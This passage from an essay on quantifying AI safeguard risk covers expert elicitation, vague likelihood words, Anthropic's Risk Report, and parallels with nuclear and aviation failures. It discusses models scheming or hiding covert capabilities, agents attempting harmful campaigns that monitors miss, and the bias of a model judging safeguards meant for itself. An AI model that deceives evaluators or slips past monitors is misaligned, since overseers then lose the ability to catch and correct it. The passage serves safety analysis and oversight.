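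Questions about safeguards are also often conditional, such as how high the risk would be with and without the monitor. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test and is using the computer game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. That would show whether a model can predict the effect of a single change, which is the kind of prediction a manager wants about a safeguard.

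The most awkward objection is that a model may be judging safeguards meant for itself or its successors. Jackson and colleagues call this "epistemic circularity" and warn that more capable models may give biased or strategic answers. The early panel run by Barrett and colleagues gave a low probability, 19%, to only one doubt, that models would scheme and get around their fine-tuning. This result is suggestive, but the estimate may have been reasonable for the models of the time, and one answer from a small model is hardly evidence of a motive.

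Human experts can have a conflict of interest too, particularly if they work for the developer. An analyst can test a model for simple favouritism by giving it the same test record with the monitored agent attributed sometimes to the model's own developer and sometimes to a competitor. She can also put the questions to models from other developers. But a model that recognised the experiment could give unbiased answers in it and biased ones later. It could also answer every seed question honestly and understate only the miss probability that mattered. Good scores on the seed questions can't rule this out, and neither can agreement between models that might share a motive.

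If the agent, the monitor and the simulated experts all use the same model, one flaw could cause the agent to attempt harm, the monitor to miss it and the simulated panel to call the risk negligible. This would be a common-cause failure affecting both the safeguard and the risk estimate. The institute describes automated forecasts as a supplement to human elicitation. When assessing a safeguard, the human experts should make their estimates before they see the models'. Otherwise they may anchor on the models' figures, and their agreement with the models would no longer be an independent check.

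## How do AI developers state these probabilities, and what would elicitation change?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates catastrophic risk in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. By August the rating was "low". Readers can tell that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

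### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. Its argument on misalignment consists of eight claims, some with several sub-claims.

The report carefully defines misalignment, and the blogger thezvi goes through its definitions one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. "Pervasive" misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. "Context-dependent" misalignment occurs in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research. The definitions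 thezvi covers don't include any likelihood words, and he writes that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definition either.

The claims fit into a formula. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm not prevented

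| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not stated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee its models. It supports many of the other claims. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

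Anthropic concludes that the evidence probably still supports a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty and recent security incidents. As thezvi points out, Claim 8 alone puts the risk at "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating couldn't have been "very low". If Anthropic had used numerical probabilities, it would have seen this when it added them up.

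The pervasive kind depends heavily on Claim 3, because the harm has no stated limit and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent that harm. Claim 3 says that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, two with the word "unlikely" and two with "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a reader starts at even odds. Either "unlikely" argument alone would bring her to 20%, and either "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If all four are independent, her odds become

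(0.20/0.80)² × (0.35/0.65)² ≈ 0.018

which is a probability of about 1.8%. If all four repeat a single observation, she should stay near 20%.

The arguments do have something in common. The two "unlikely" ones draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and on its alignment assessment, neither of which revealed severe misalignment. If models can hide it, that record means little, and she is left with the other two arguments and a probability of 22%. If she also reads "unlikely" in Claim 1 as a 20% chance that models do have strong covert capabilities, her estimate becomes

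0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 22% ≈ 5.9%

This is more than three times the figure for independent arguments. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, so Claim 1 is a possible common-cause failure within the argument.

### What readers make of likelihood words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the wording.

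Words convey small probabilities even less accurately. In 2004 Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told some heart patients that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect of their medicine, and gave others a number instead. Patients who read the word put the chance at 18% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read the number. European regulators use "rare" for a chance between 0.01% and 0.1%.

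Some organisations define each probability word. The table compares the scales used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the American intelligence agencies and EFSA.

| Word | IPCC | US intelligence | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale but only "unlikely" on the other two. None of the three includes "somewhat unlikely". Publishing a scale also doesn't ensure that readers follow it. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from an IPCC report, and the readers took the probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could consult the scale. Printing the numerical range beside each word helped.

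Two readers of Anthropic's report could therefore infer very different risks. One might read "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance that pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to mitigate it. If the other reads them as 15% and 55%, the chance is 6.8%, over 30 times higher. Even a fixed scale like the IPCC's would be too coarse for a single safeguard layer, because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. That category would include both the monitor's target miss probability of 0.001% and one a hundred times higher.

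A developer can also have a number and publish only a vaguer description of it. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its policy treats the acceleration as an early warning. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for a factor of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

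Anthropic's researchers sometimes give numbers. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that one of them put the chance of extinction above 10%. That doesn't contradict the August report, which covers only the models of the time, but readers can't compare a percentage with the report's "low".

### Why METR agreed

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

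The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating itself. A developer can carry some confidence in a good safeguard over to its next model, but limited capability stops being a reason for a low rating as models improve. A rating is also weak evidence if the same methods would have produced a similar one for a more dangerous model. Suppose the methods lead to a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still think there is a 16% chance after seeing a "low" rating.

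In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised an informal elicitation by Anthropic. For its February report, Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, as part of an argument that the models could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In a survey of 20 people, even if all 20 actually answered no, the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would say yes would be 14%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

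In its study of simulated deployment, OpenAI made numerical predictions and later checked them against real use, so readers can see how large the errors were. Nobody will be able to measure the error in Anthropic's "somewhat unlikely". But OpenAI was predicting behaviour common enough to count, while Anthropic was judging catastrophes that have not happened, so the two documents can't show which company's models are safer.

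METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Developers' own reports can rarely be compared in this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

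### Rewriting one claim

Several of Anthropic's claims are, in effect, that it would have noticed a problem. In April it argued that its tests would probably have detected coherent misalignment in its Mythos Preview model, a claim that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has questioned. Claim 5.1 is about agents working inside the company. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* breaks it into four steps: a model that attempted harm would probably try several times, Anthropic would probably be monitoring many of the attempts, it would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably limit the damage. If each "probably" means 80%, the chance that all four steps hold is only 41%, which few people would call "likely".

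There is also evidence against the assurance. thezvi notes that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

A developer with a monitor like the one in the running example might write: "If our agents attempted serious harm, we would be likely to notice." An analyst could turn this into a target question:

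> Suppose that in the first half of 2027, agents running the current model carry out 1,000 harmful campaigns during the developer's internal work. A campaign is one or more attempts at a single aim on the attached list. Outside investigators later examine complete records. In how many campaigns will they find that no staff member learned of any attempt within seven days of the first?

The question leaves out whether the campaign succeeds. If the analyst asked how many campaigns would end in catastrophe, an expert could answer "almost none" just because today's agents are not capable enough, and the analyst wouldn't learn what she thought of the monitoring. The analyst would ask separately about success and about how many campaigns to expect in a year.

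**The panel** would have about 12 members, none of them employed or funded by the developer. It would include people who build and test monitors, a specialist in fraud or computer security, and at least one public critic of the developer's safety claims. An outside body would appoint the facilitator. The developer's staff would present the evidence and answer questions. They would also record their own estimates, which the analyst would keep separate from the panel's.

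**The seed questions** could be the mixed set of about 20 described earlier, plus some about how long developers take to notice faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Experts could estimate how many days similar faults at other companies lasted before anyone noticed, using cases that are not yet public. Such questions test the judgement behind "we would notice" more directly than benchmark scores do.

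**The answers** would be quantiles, given privately before and after a discussion. Four of the experts might end up with these:

| Campaigns unnoticed out of 1,000 | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Expert 3 | 5 | 40 | 250 |
| Expert 4 | 30 | 200 | 600 |

All four experts could agree with the developer's original sentence, since even Expert 4's median means that staff notice 80% of campaigns. Yet her median is 67 times as high as Expert 1's. Readers can't see this disagreement in the sentence, though whether the developer should pay for another safeguard layer probably depends on which expert is right.

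**A question on dependence** is essential, because the developer's argument relies on agents making repeated attempts. If the monitoring misses 30% of attempts and the misses are independent, a campaign of ten attempts goes unnoticed about six times in a million. But suppose that one campaign in ten is of a kind that the monitoring never detects, and that it misses 22% of attempts in the others. It still misses 30% of attempts overall, but now 10% of the campaigns go unnoticed. The analyst could ask:

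> Of 100 campaigns in which nobody noticed the first nine attempts, in how many would nobody notice the tenth?

An expert who believes the misses are independent should answer 30, and one who suspects a blind spot like this should answer nearly 100. Asking about the second attempt after one miss would reveal much less, because the same two experts would answer 30 and 48. The analyst should also ask how each expert's estimate would change if models had strong covert capabilities, since the rest of the argument depends on that.

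**The record** would document the elicitation and set dates for the analyst to score the estimates. An outside body would hold a copy so that nobody could revise it later. Investigators may never have 1,000 real campaigns to count, but a separate team could stage 100 and ask the experts to predict the result. Expert 1 would expect staff to miss none or one, and Expert 4 would expect them to miss about 20. If they missed none, a miss rate as high as Expert 4's median would be practically impossible for staged campaigns, though she could still argue that real ones are different. The same result would provide little evidence about whether Expert 1's or Expert 2's median was closer, because it has a 74% chance under Expert 1's and 37% under Expert 2's.

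The record would also show how the developer's opinion changes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" in February, then in August reclassified the February risk as "low". With numbers on record, readers could see how large the correction was and whether the original range had allowed for it.

### Cost, secrecy and conflicts of interest

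Cost would be a minor obstacle. Twelve experts working four days each at $1,500 a day would charge $72,000 in total, and preparation and staged campaigns would add to that. Finding the experts would be harder, as SaferAI discovered. A panel could not work through eight claims and all their sub-claims at this level of detail, so the developer would have to choose the few that matter most, and Anthropic should start with Claim 1.

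Time is a bigger problem, because preparing and running a formal elicitation can take one to five months. METR's October review appeared 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covers, and Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5, in the meantime. A standing panel could work faster by revisiting only the questions that a new model affects, but some of its estimates would still be out of date when the developer published them.

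Secrecy limits what the public could check. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A panel on safeguards would face a further restriction, because a list of the attempts that monitoring misses would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. The developer could publish the overall quantiles and keep the details confidential. Readers would then have to take the panel's reasoning on trust, though they could see how well its members had scored on the seed questions.

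The developer would also keep much of its control over the process. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. For the November assessment, it could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. These terms are better, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access still has a reason not to offend it. A panel whose members hoped to be invited back would have the same reason, so the outside body should appoint them for a fixed term and the developer should have no say in renewing it.

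No rule for appointing experts would make up for missing evidence. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could question the company's reasoning but not look for facts it had left out or didn't know. A panel that met in February 2026 and assumed the biological weapons filters were running on all traffic would have been wrong about part of it, however well calibrated its members were.

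## Do such numbers deserve to guide decisions?

Engineers in other industries have estimated the probabilities of rare disasters for more than half a century, long enough to compare some of their figures with what happened.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

In 1957 the United States Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the chance of a major reactor accident. The result was around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

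The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 replaced the poll with event trees and fault trees. It predicted one accident with damage to the reactor core per 20,000 reactor-years, according to a forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*. The Three Mile Island accident came after about 500 reactor-years. If the prediction was right, the chance of an accident that early was only 2.5%, though the study hadn't covered Three Mile Island's type of reactor.

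A review panel, the Lewis Committee, called the study's error bounds "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a reply from the electricity industry's research institute, which conceded that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much. When the NRC later repeated the exercise for five plants, it noted that experience had revealed both failures that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including failures with a common cause, and new ways to recover from an accident in progress. The study had therefore understated some risks and overstated others.

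*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared such predictions with the whole history of nuclear power, then 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Even the most cautious official figures implied about one core-damage accident and 0.1 large releases of radioactivity over that period. There had been three to five core-damage accidents and two to four large releases, depending on how one counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima.

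They warn that these counts are too small for broad conclusions. If the official figures were right, 15,000 reactor-years would produce three or more core-damage accidents by chance about 19% of the time, and two or more large releases about 1% of the time. But the official figures don't cover Chernobyl's type of reactor. Without Chernobyl, and with Fukushima counted once, there was one large release, and the chance of at least one was about 14%.

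To get more data, Sornette and colleagues turned to 99 nuclear incidents that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. Losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as safety analyses predicted. The losses followed a power law:

P(loss ≥ S) = C/S^0.7

A loss ten times as large was therefore only five times as rare. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the share that caused very large losses didn't noticeably change. Operators had become better at preventing incidents, but apparently not at stopping them from getting worse.

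Sornette and colleagues blame cascades, in which each failure makes the next more likely or more damaging. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) make the related criticism that the standard calculation can't represent dependence between the events that start an accident and the protections that should stop it. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami that endangered the reactors also disabled their backup generators. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that earlier statistical studies almost universally found the official analyses far too optimistic.

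Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would be 39% if the engineers' estimate were right and about one in a million if the managers' were.

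Feynman trusted engineering analysis, which starts from known physical laws, rather than engineers' hunches. Rae and Alexander quote his complaint that "engineering judgement" at NASA just meant making up numbers.

### Why predictions about airliners held up

Airliners are about as safe as their certifiers predict. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, finds this puzzling, because certifiers seem to use the same method as nuclear regulators. They test components, then use a model to combine the results into a claim that no test could support directly. The tests are also open to dispute. To test whether an engine survives a bird strike, testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and specialists still argue about what kind of birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Birds also fly in flocks, so two engines may not fail independently.

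Downer's explanation is that certifiers actually rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They check how similar designs have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes are small, and assume that the new model will do about as well. This works only if the industry has a great deal of service experience and changes its designs slowly enough for that experience to stay relevant. For example, manufacturers put electronic flight controls in airliners only after air forces had used them for decades.

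The aviation industry also has to learn from accidents to make aircraft safer. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because cracks had formed at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had failed to reveal these cracks. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

Concorde departed from the standard design and had a worse safety record, with one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. At that rate, the Boeing 737 would have had more than 4,600 fatal crashes in the roughly 232 million flights it made over the same period. But one crash is weak evidence. Even if Concorde's true rate had been one in a million flights, it would have had a 5% chance of at least one crash.

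The nuclear industry lacks both conditions that make prediction possible. In 2011 the world had only about 400 working reactors, and their designs varied widely. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said those accidents had little bearing on other plants. Downer replies that, if so, other plants' years without an accident also have little bearing on a given plant.

An AI monitor would have far more operating experience than any reactor, since deployed models handle billions of queries a day. That makes its ordinary failures predictable, as airliners' are. OpenAI's forecasts of common misbehaviour fit that comparison, since they were mostly right to within a factor of two to five. But developers replace their models every few months, which no aircraft manufacturer would do. They may also never learn that a monitor missed something, whereas a plane crash is always noticed. For catastrophic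 failures, AI therefore looks much more like nuclear power, with little relevant experience and designs that keep changing. A developer could move somewhat closer to aviation by never changing the agent and the monitor at the same time, so that part of the record still applies after each change.

### What experts are good at judging

Rae and Alexander reviewed research on experts' judgements of major accidents. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only for local causal mechanisms that people understand well. For example, an expert can calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but has no such advantage in predicting how governments will respond.

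Rae and Alexander consider three advantages that an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and a general skill at forecasting. None helps much with major accidents, where past cases are few and nobody finds out whether the estimates were right. In one study, insurance underwriters judged risks of death only slightly better than lay people did, although they saw data on these risks in their daily work. Rae and Alexander also warn of "probative blindness", their term for activities that make people feel safer but cannot reveal a danger. They would rather have experts describe the sources of risk and the quality of the evidence than give the risk a number.

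Their conclusion implies that an engineer who knows the system can probably judge how often the monitor will go offline or raise an alarm too late, but that this knowledge will help her much less to predict how a more capable agent will behave next year. However, most of the studies that compared experts with lay people didn't measure whose estimates were closer to the truth, so experts' estimates may be good, but nobody has shown that they are. Seed questions could help to measure experts' accuracy on safeguards that fail often enough for the failures to be counted.

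### Should estimates of extinction influence policy?

The dispute is sharpest over the probability that AI will cause human extinction, often called "p(doom)". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or relying on her own track record. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and there is no theory from which to derive its probability. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance by 2100 at 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

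Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't justify trusting small probabilities either, because overestimating rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who predict separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score better, an analyst would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

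The example overstates the difficulty of the task. Most of the noise comes from scoring the two people on different events. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. An analyst would need only about 300 comparable, independent events to choose between forecasts of 1% and one in a million. If none of them happened, the evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

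The harder problem is finding comparable events. Nobody has 300 independent cases that resemble extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no record can settle how likely it is. For a monitor's misses, other monitors and earlier agents provide cases that are at least similar. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against p(doom) than against a miss probability.

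They also argue that a government's restrictions on people's freedom are legitimate only if it can justify them, and that a guess is not a justification. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But a developer that deploys a powerful agent because "the monitor hardly ever misses" is also using an estimate to impose a risk on other people, so by the same reasoning it should have to justify that estimate.

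Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should do well in that case too. That seems right, and the standard is hard to meet. The reader's point also gives Narayanan and Kapoor less reason to be confident that restricting AI development would be a mistake.

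In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford doubts that exchanging such figures starts a useful conversation. He points out that people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation. The usual way to discipline forecasters is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but this doesn't work if the event would leave nobody alive to check the forecast. Even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Likewise, the manager could know the correct miss probability and still not know which kinds of action get past the monitor.

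Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller losses, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about larger ones. For example, if losses from AI followed the same power law as the nuclear data, losses above $100 billion would be about 126 times as rare as losses above $100 million. But nobody knows whether they do, and a catastrophe might not resemble any smaller incident.

### The case for stating numbers

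Anyone who makes a decision about a safeguard acts as if some probability were true. Suppose the monitor faces 1,000 harmful attempts a year, and one miss in fifty causes $20 million of damage. A second layer would stop 90% of the misses and cost $300,000 a year. If p is the monitor's miss probability, the damage that the second layer prevents each year is

1,000 × p × 0.02 × 0.9 × $20 million = $360 million × p

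The layer pays for itself if p is above about 0.083%. A manager who rejects it to save money is acting as if p were lower, even if he has never written down a figure. This argument doesn't make any estimate more accurate, but it shows that avoiding numbers only hides the guess.

A number is also easier to dispute than a phrase. In 1961 American military chiefs privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. Fifty years later the Central Intelligence Agency reported a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that when President Obama asked for numbers, the agency's deputy director said 60% and another official said 95%. The deputy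 director explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Asking for numbers revealed a disagreement that the phrase had hidden, though Obama wondered whether the numbers disguised uncertainty.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in vague language. Their 2015 draft used 764,448 forecasts of world events, and the later version, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328. The researchers rounded each numerical forecast to the middle of a wider category, as if the forecaster had used words, and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

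| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official likelihood terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two categories, such as "we judge" or not | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' averages are so large partly because their original scores were close to perfect. On the median question, their losses were 1.7%, 55% and 142%.

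For most forecasters, a scale of seven defined terms was almost as good as a number, while loose phrases were much worse. This is strong evidence against undefined words such as "low", but weak evidence about miss probabilities, because people made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed and few of the events were extremely unlikely. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts below about 14%, the typical score across all forecasters improved slightly, although superforecasters' scores got worse. Before applying the logarithmic score, they changed every forecast of 0% to 1%, so that test can't show whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.001%.

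The argument that numbers can be scored has the same limitation, because scoring works only when outcomes are known soon and the events happen often enough. The other two arguments, that decisions imply probabilities and that numbers expose disagreements, also apply to rare events, but they justify only stating a number and give no reason to believe it.

### What evidence should policy admit?

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) takes AI extinction risk much more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but sympathises with their standard of evidence. She compares science to a court, where judges exclude hearsay even when it would help them find the truth, because a system that admitted it would be easy to abuse. Scientists similarly ignore some good evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can agree on what remains. Cotra expects that governments that relaxed this standard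 would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules on AI.

The drawback is delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that scientists took about 80 more years to reach a consensus. She fears that there won't be that much time with AI. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools made programmers slightly slower. When it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the experiment failed because participants dropped out or switched tasks to avoid working without AI. Still, Cotra thinks that researchers could reach a consensus on AI risks soon enough to support technical standards.

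Governments could require stronger evidence for measures that are more costly or harder to reverse. An expert panel's estimate might then be enough to justify making developers report incidents, but not to justify banning a class of models. Cotra's warning suggests a limit to this approach, because some harms can't be reversed either, and they could happen while governments wait for better evidence.

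### Keeping ignorance apart from chance

A single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn (2026) separates them with an example in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and must estimate the chance that the next roll shows a star.

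You know of only one side with a star, so the evidence's support for a star, which Lohn calls the belief, is 1/6. You also know that two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If you instead give each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the probability is 42%. The probability depends on what you assume about the unseen sides, but the belief and the plausibility don't.

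In general, an expert divides her confidence into three parts that add up to 1: C for evidence that the event will happen, N for evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C/(C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

Suppose an expert is judging whether the monitor has a serious blind spot, and gives 5% to the evidence for one, 55% to the evidence against and 40% to ignorance. Her belief is 5%, her plausibility 45% and her probability 8.3%. Another expert might also say 8.3% after examining all the available evidence. A manager who heard only the probabilities would treat the two alike, although further testing could change the first expert's mind and probably wouldn't change the second's.

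Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. In principle, both groups could see equally little evidence for extinction and set C at 0.05%. If the sceptics gave 49.95% to the evidence against it and the concerned group gave 0.15%, the formula would produce 0.1% and 25%. The groups would then disagree about the evidence against extinction and about how much anyone knows. Nobody had asked them the questions needed to tell whether this is so.

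Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert assigns a belief of 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If each assigns the rest to ignorance, the standard method (Dempster's rule) gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If each assigns the rest to no catastrophe happening, it gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. A rival method, Yager's rule, treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, and in the second case gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but experts on AI rarely do.

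Lohn recommends the methods mainly because they communicate risk better than probabilities do. He admits that they can produce strange results and that people have had less practice with them. They are also harder to score, because an expert who always gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 100% can never be wrong.

Quantiles already provide most of this information for the miss probability itself. Lohn's approach adds more for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blind spot exists. An analyst can get much of the benefit without the formulas by asking, as Lohn suggests, how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

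### Deciding without a point estimate

**An upper bound** is sometimes enough. The table applies one expert's earlier quantiles for the monitor's miss probability to the $300,000 second layer.

| Quantile | Miss probability | Damage prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005% | $18,000 |
| 50% | 0.05% | $180,000 |
| 95% | 0.5% | $1.8 million |

The layer isn't worth buying if her median is right, but it clearly is if her upper value is right. The average is the right figure for a manager who only wants to minimise expected costs. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average miss probability is about 0.13%. At that probability the layer prevents about $480,000 of damage a year, so he should buy it even though she thinks it will probably cost more than it saves.

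An upper bound is most useful when the manager can limit the damage from a miss instead of its probability. If he restricts the agent's permissions so that no single action can cost more than $10,000, a miss probability of 0.5% means about five misses and at most $50,000 of damage in an average year. He should also repeat the calculation with 14%, the upper end of her range after the correction for overconfidence. The damage could then reach $1.4 million. If he can accept that too, he doesn't need a better estimate.

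Downer recommends a similar shift for nuclear power. Early American studies examined the consequences of a major accident, but after 1975 regulators largely stopped studying them because they considered such accidents too improbable. He proposes studying the consequences again and reconsidering evacuation plans and the practice of building several reactors on one site.

A ranking of safeguards can be correct even when the estimates behind it have large errors. If nobody knows within a factor of a hundred how often agents attempt harm, every safeguard's benefit is uncertain by the same factor and the order doesn't change. Nuclear regulators use their risk estimates in this way. The NRC uses them to sort plant components by their importance to safety, to rank incidents and to help decide what kind of inspection team to send. It never decides a matter on a risk estimate alone, and also considers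 safety margins, multiple layers of protection and monitoring. Sornette and colleagues note that specialists have long regarded these risk analyses as a guide to improving safety and not as a measure of the true risk.

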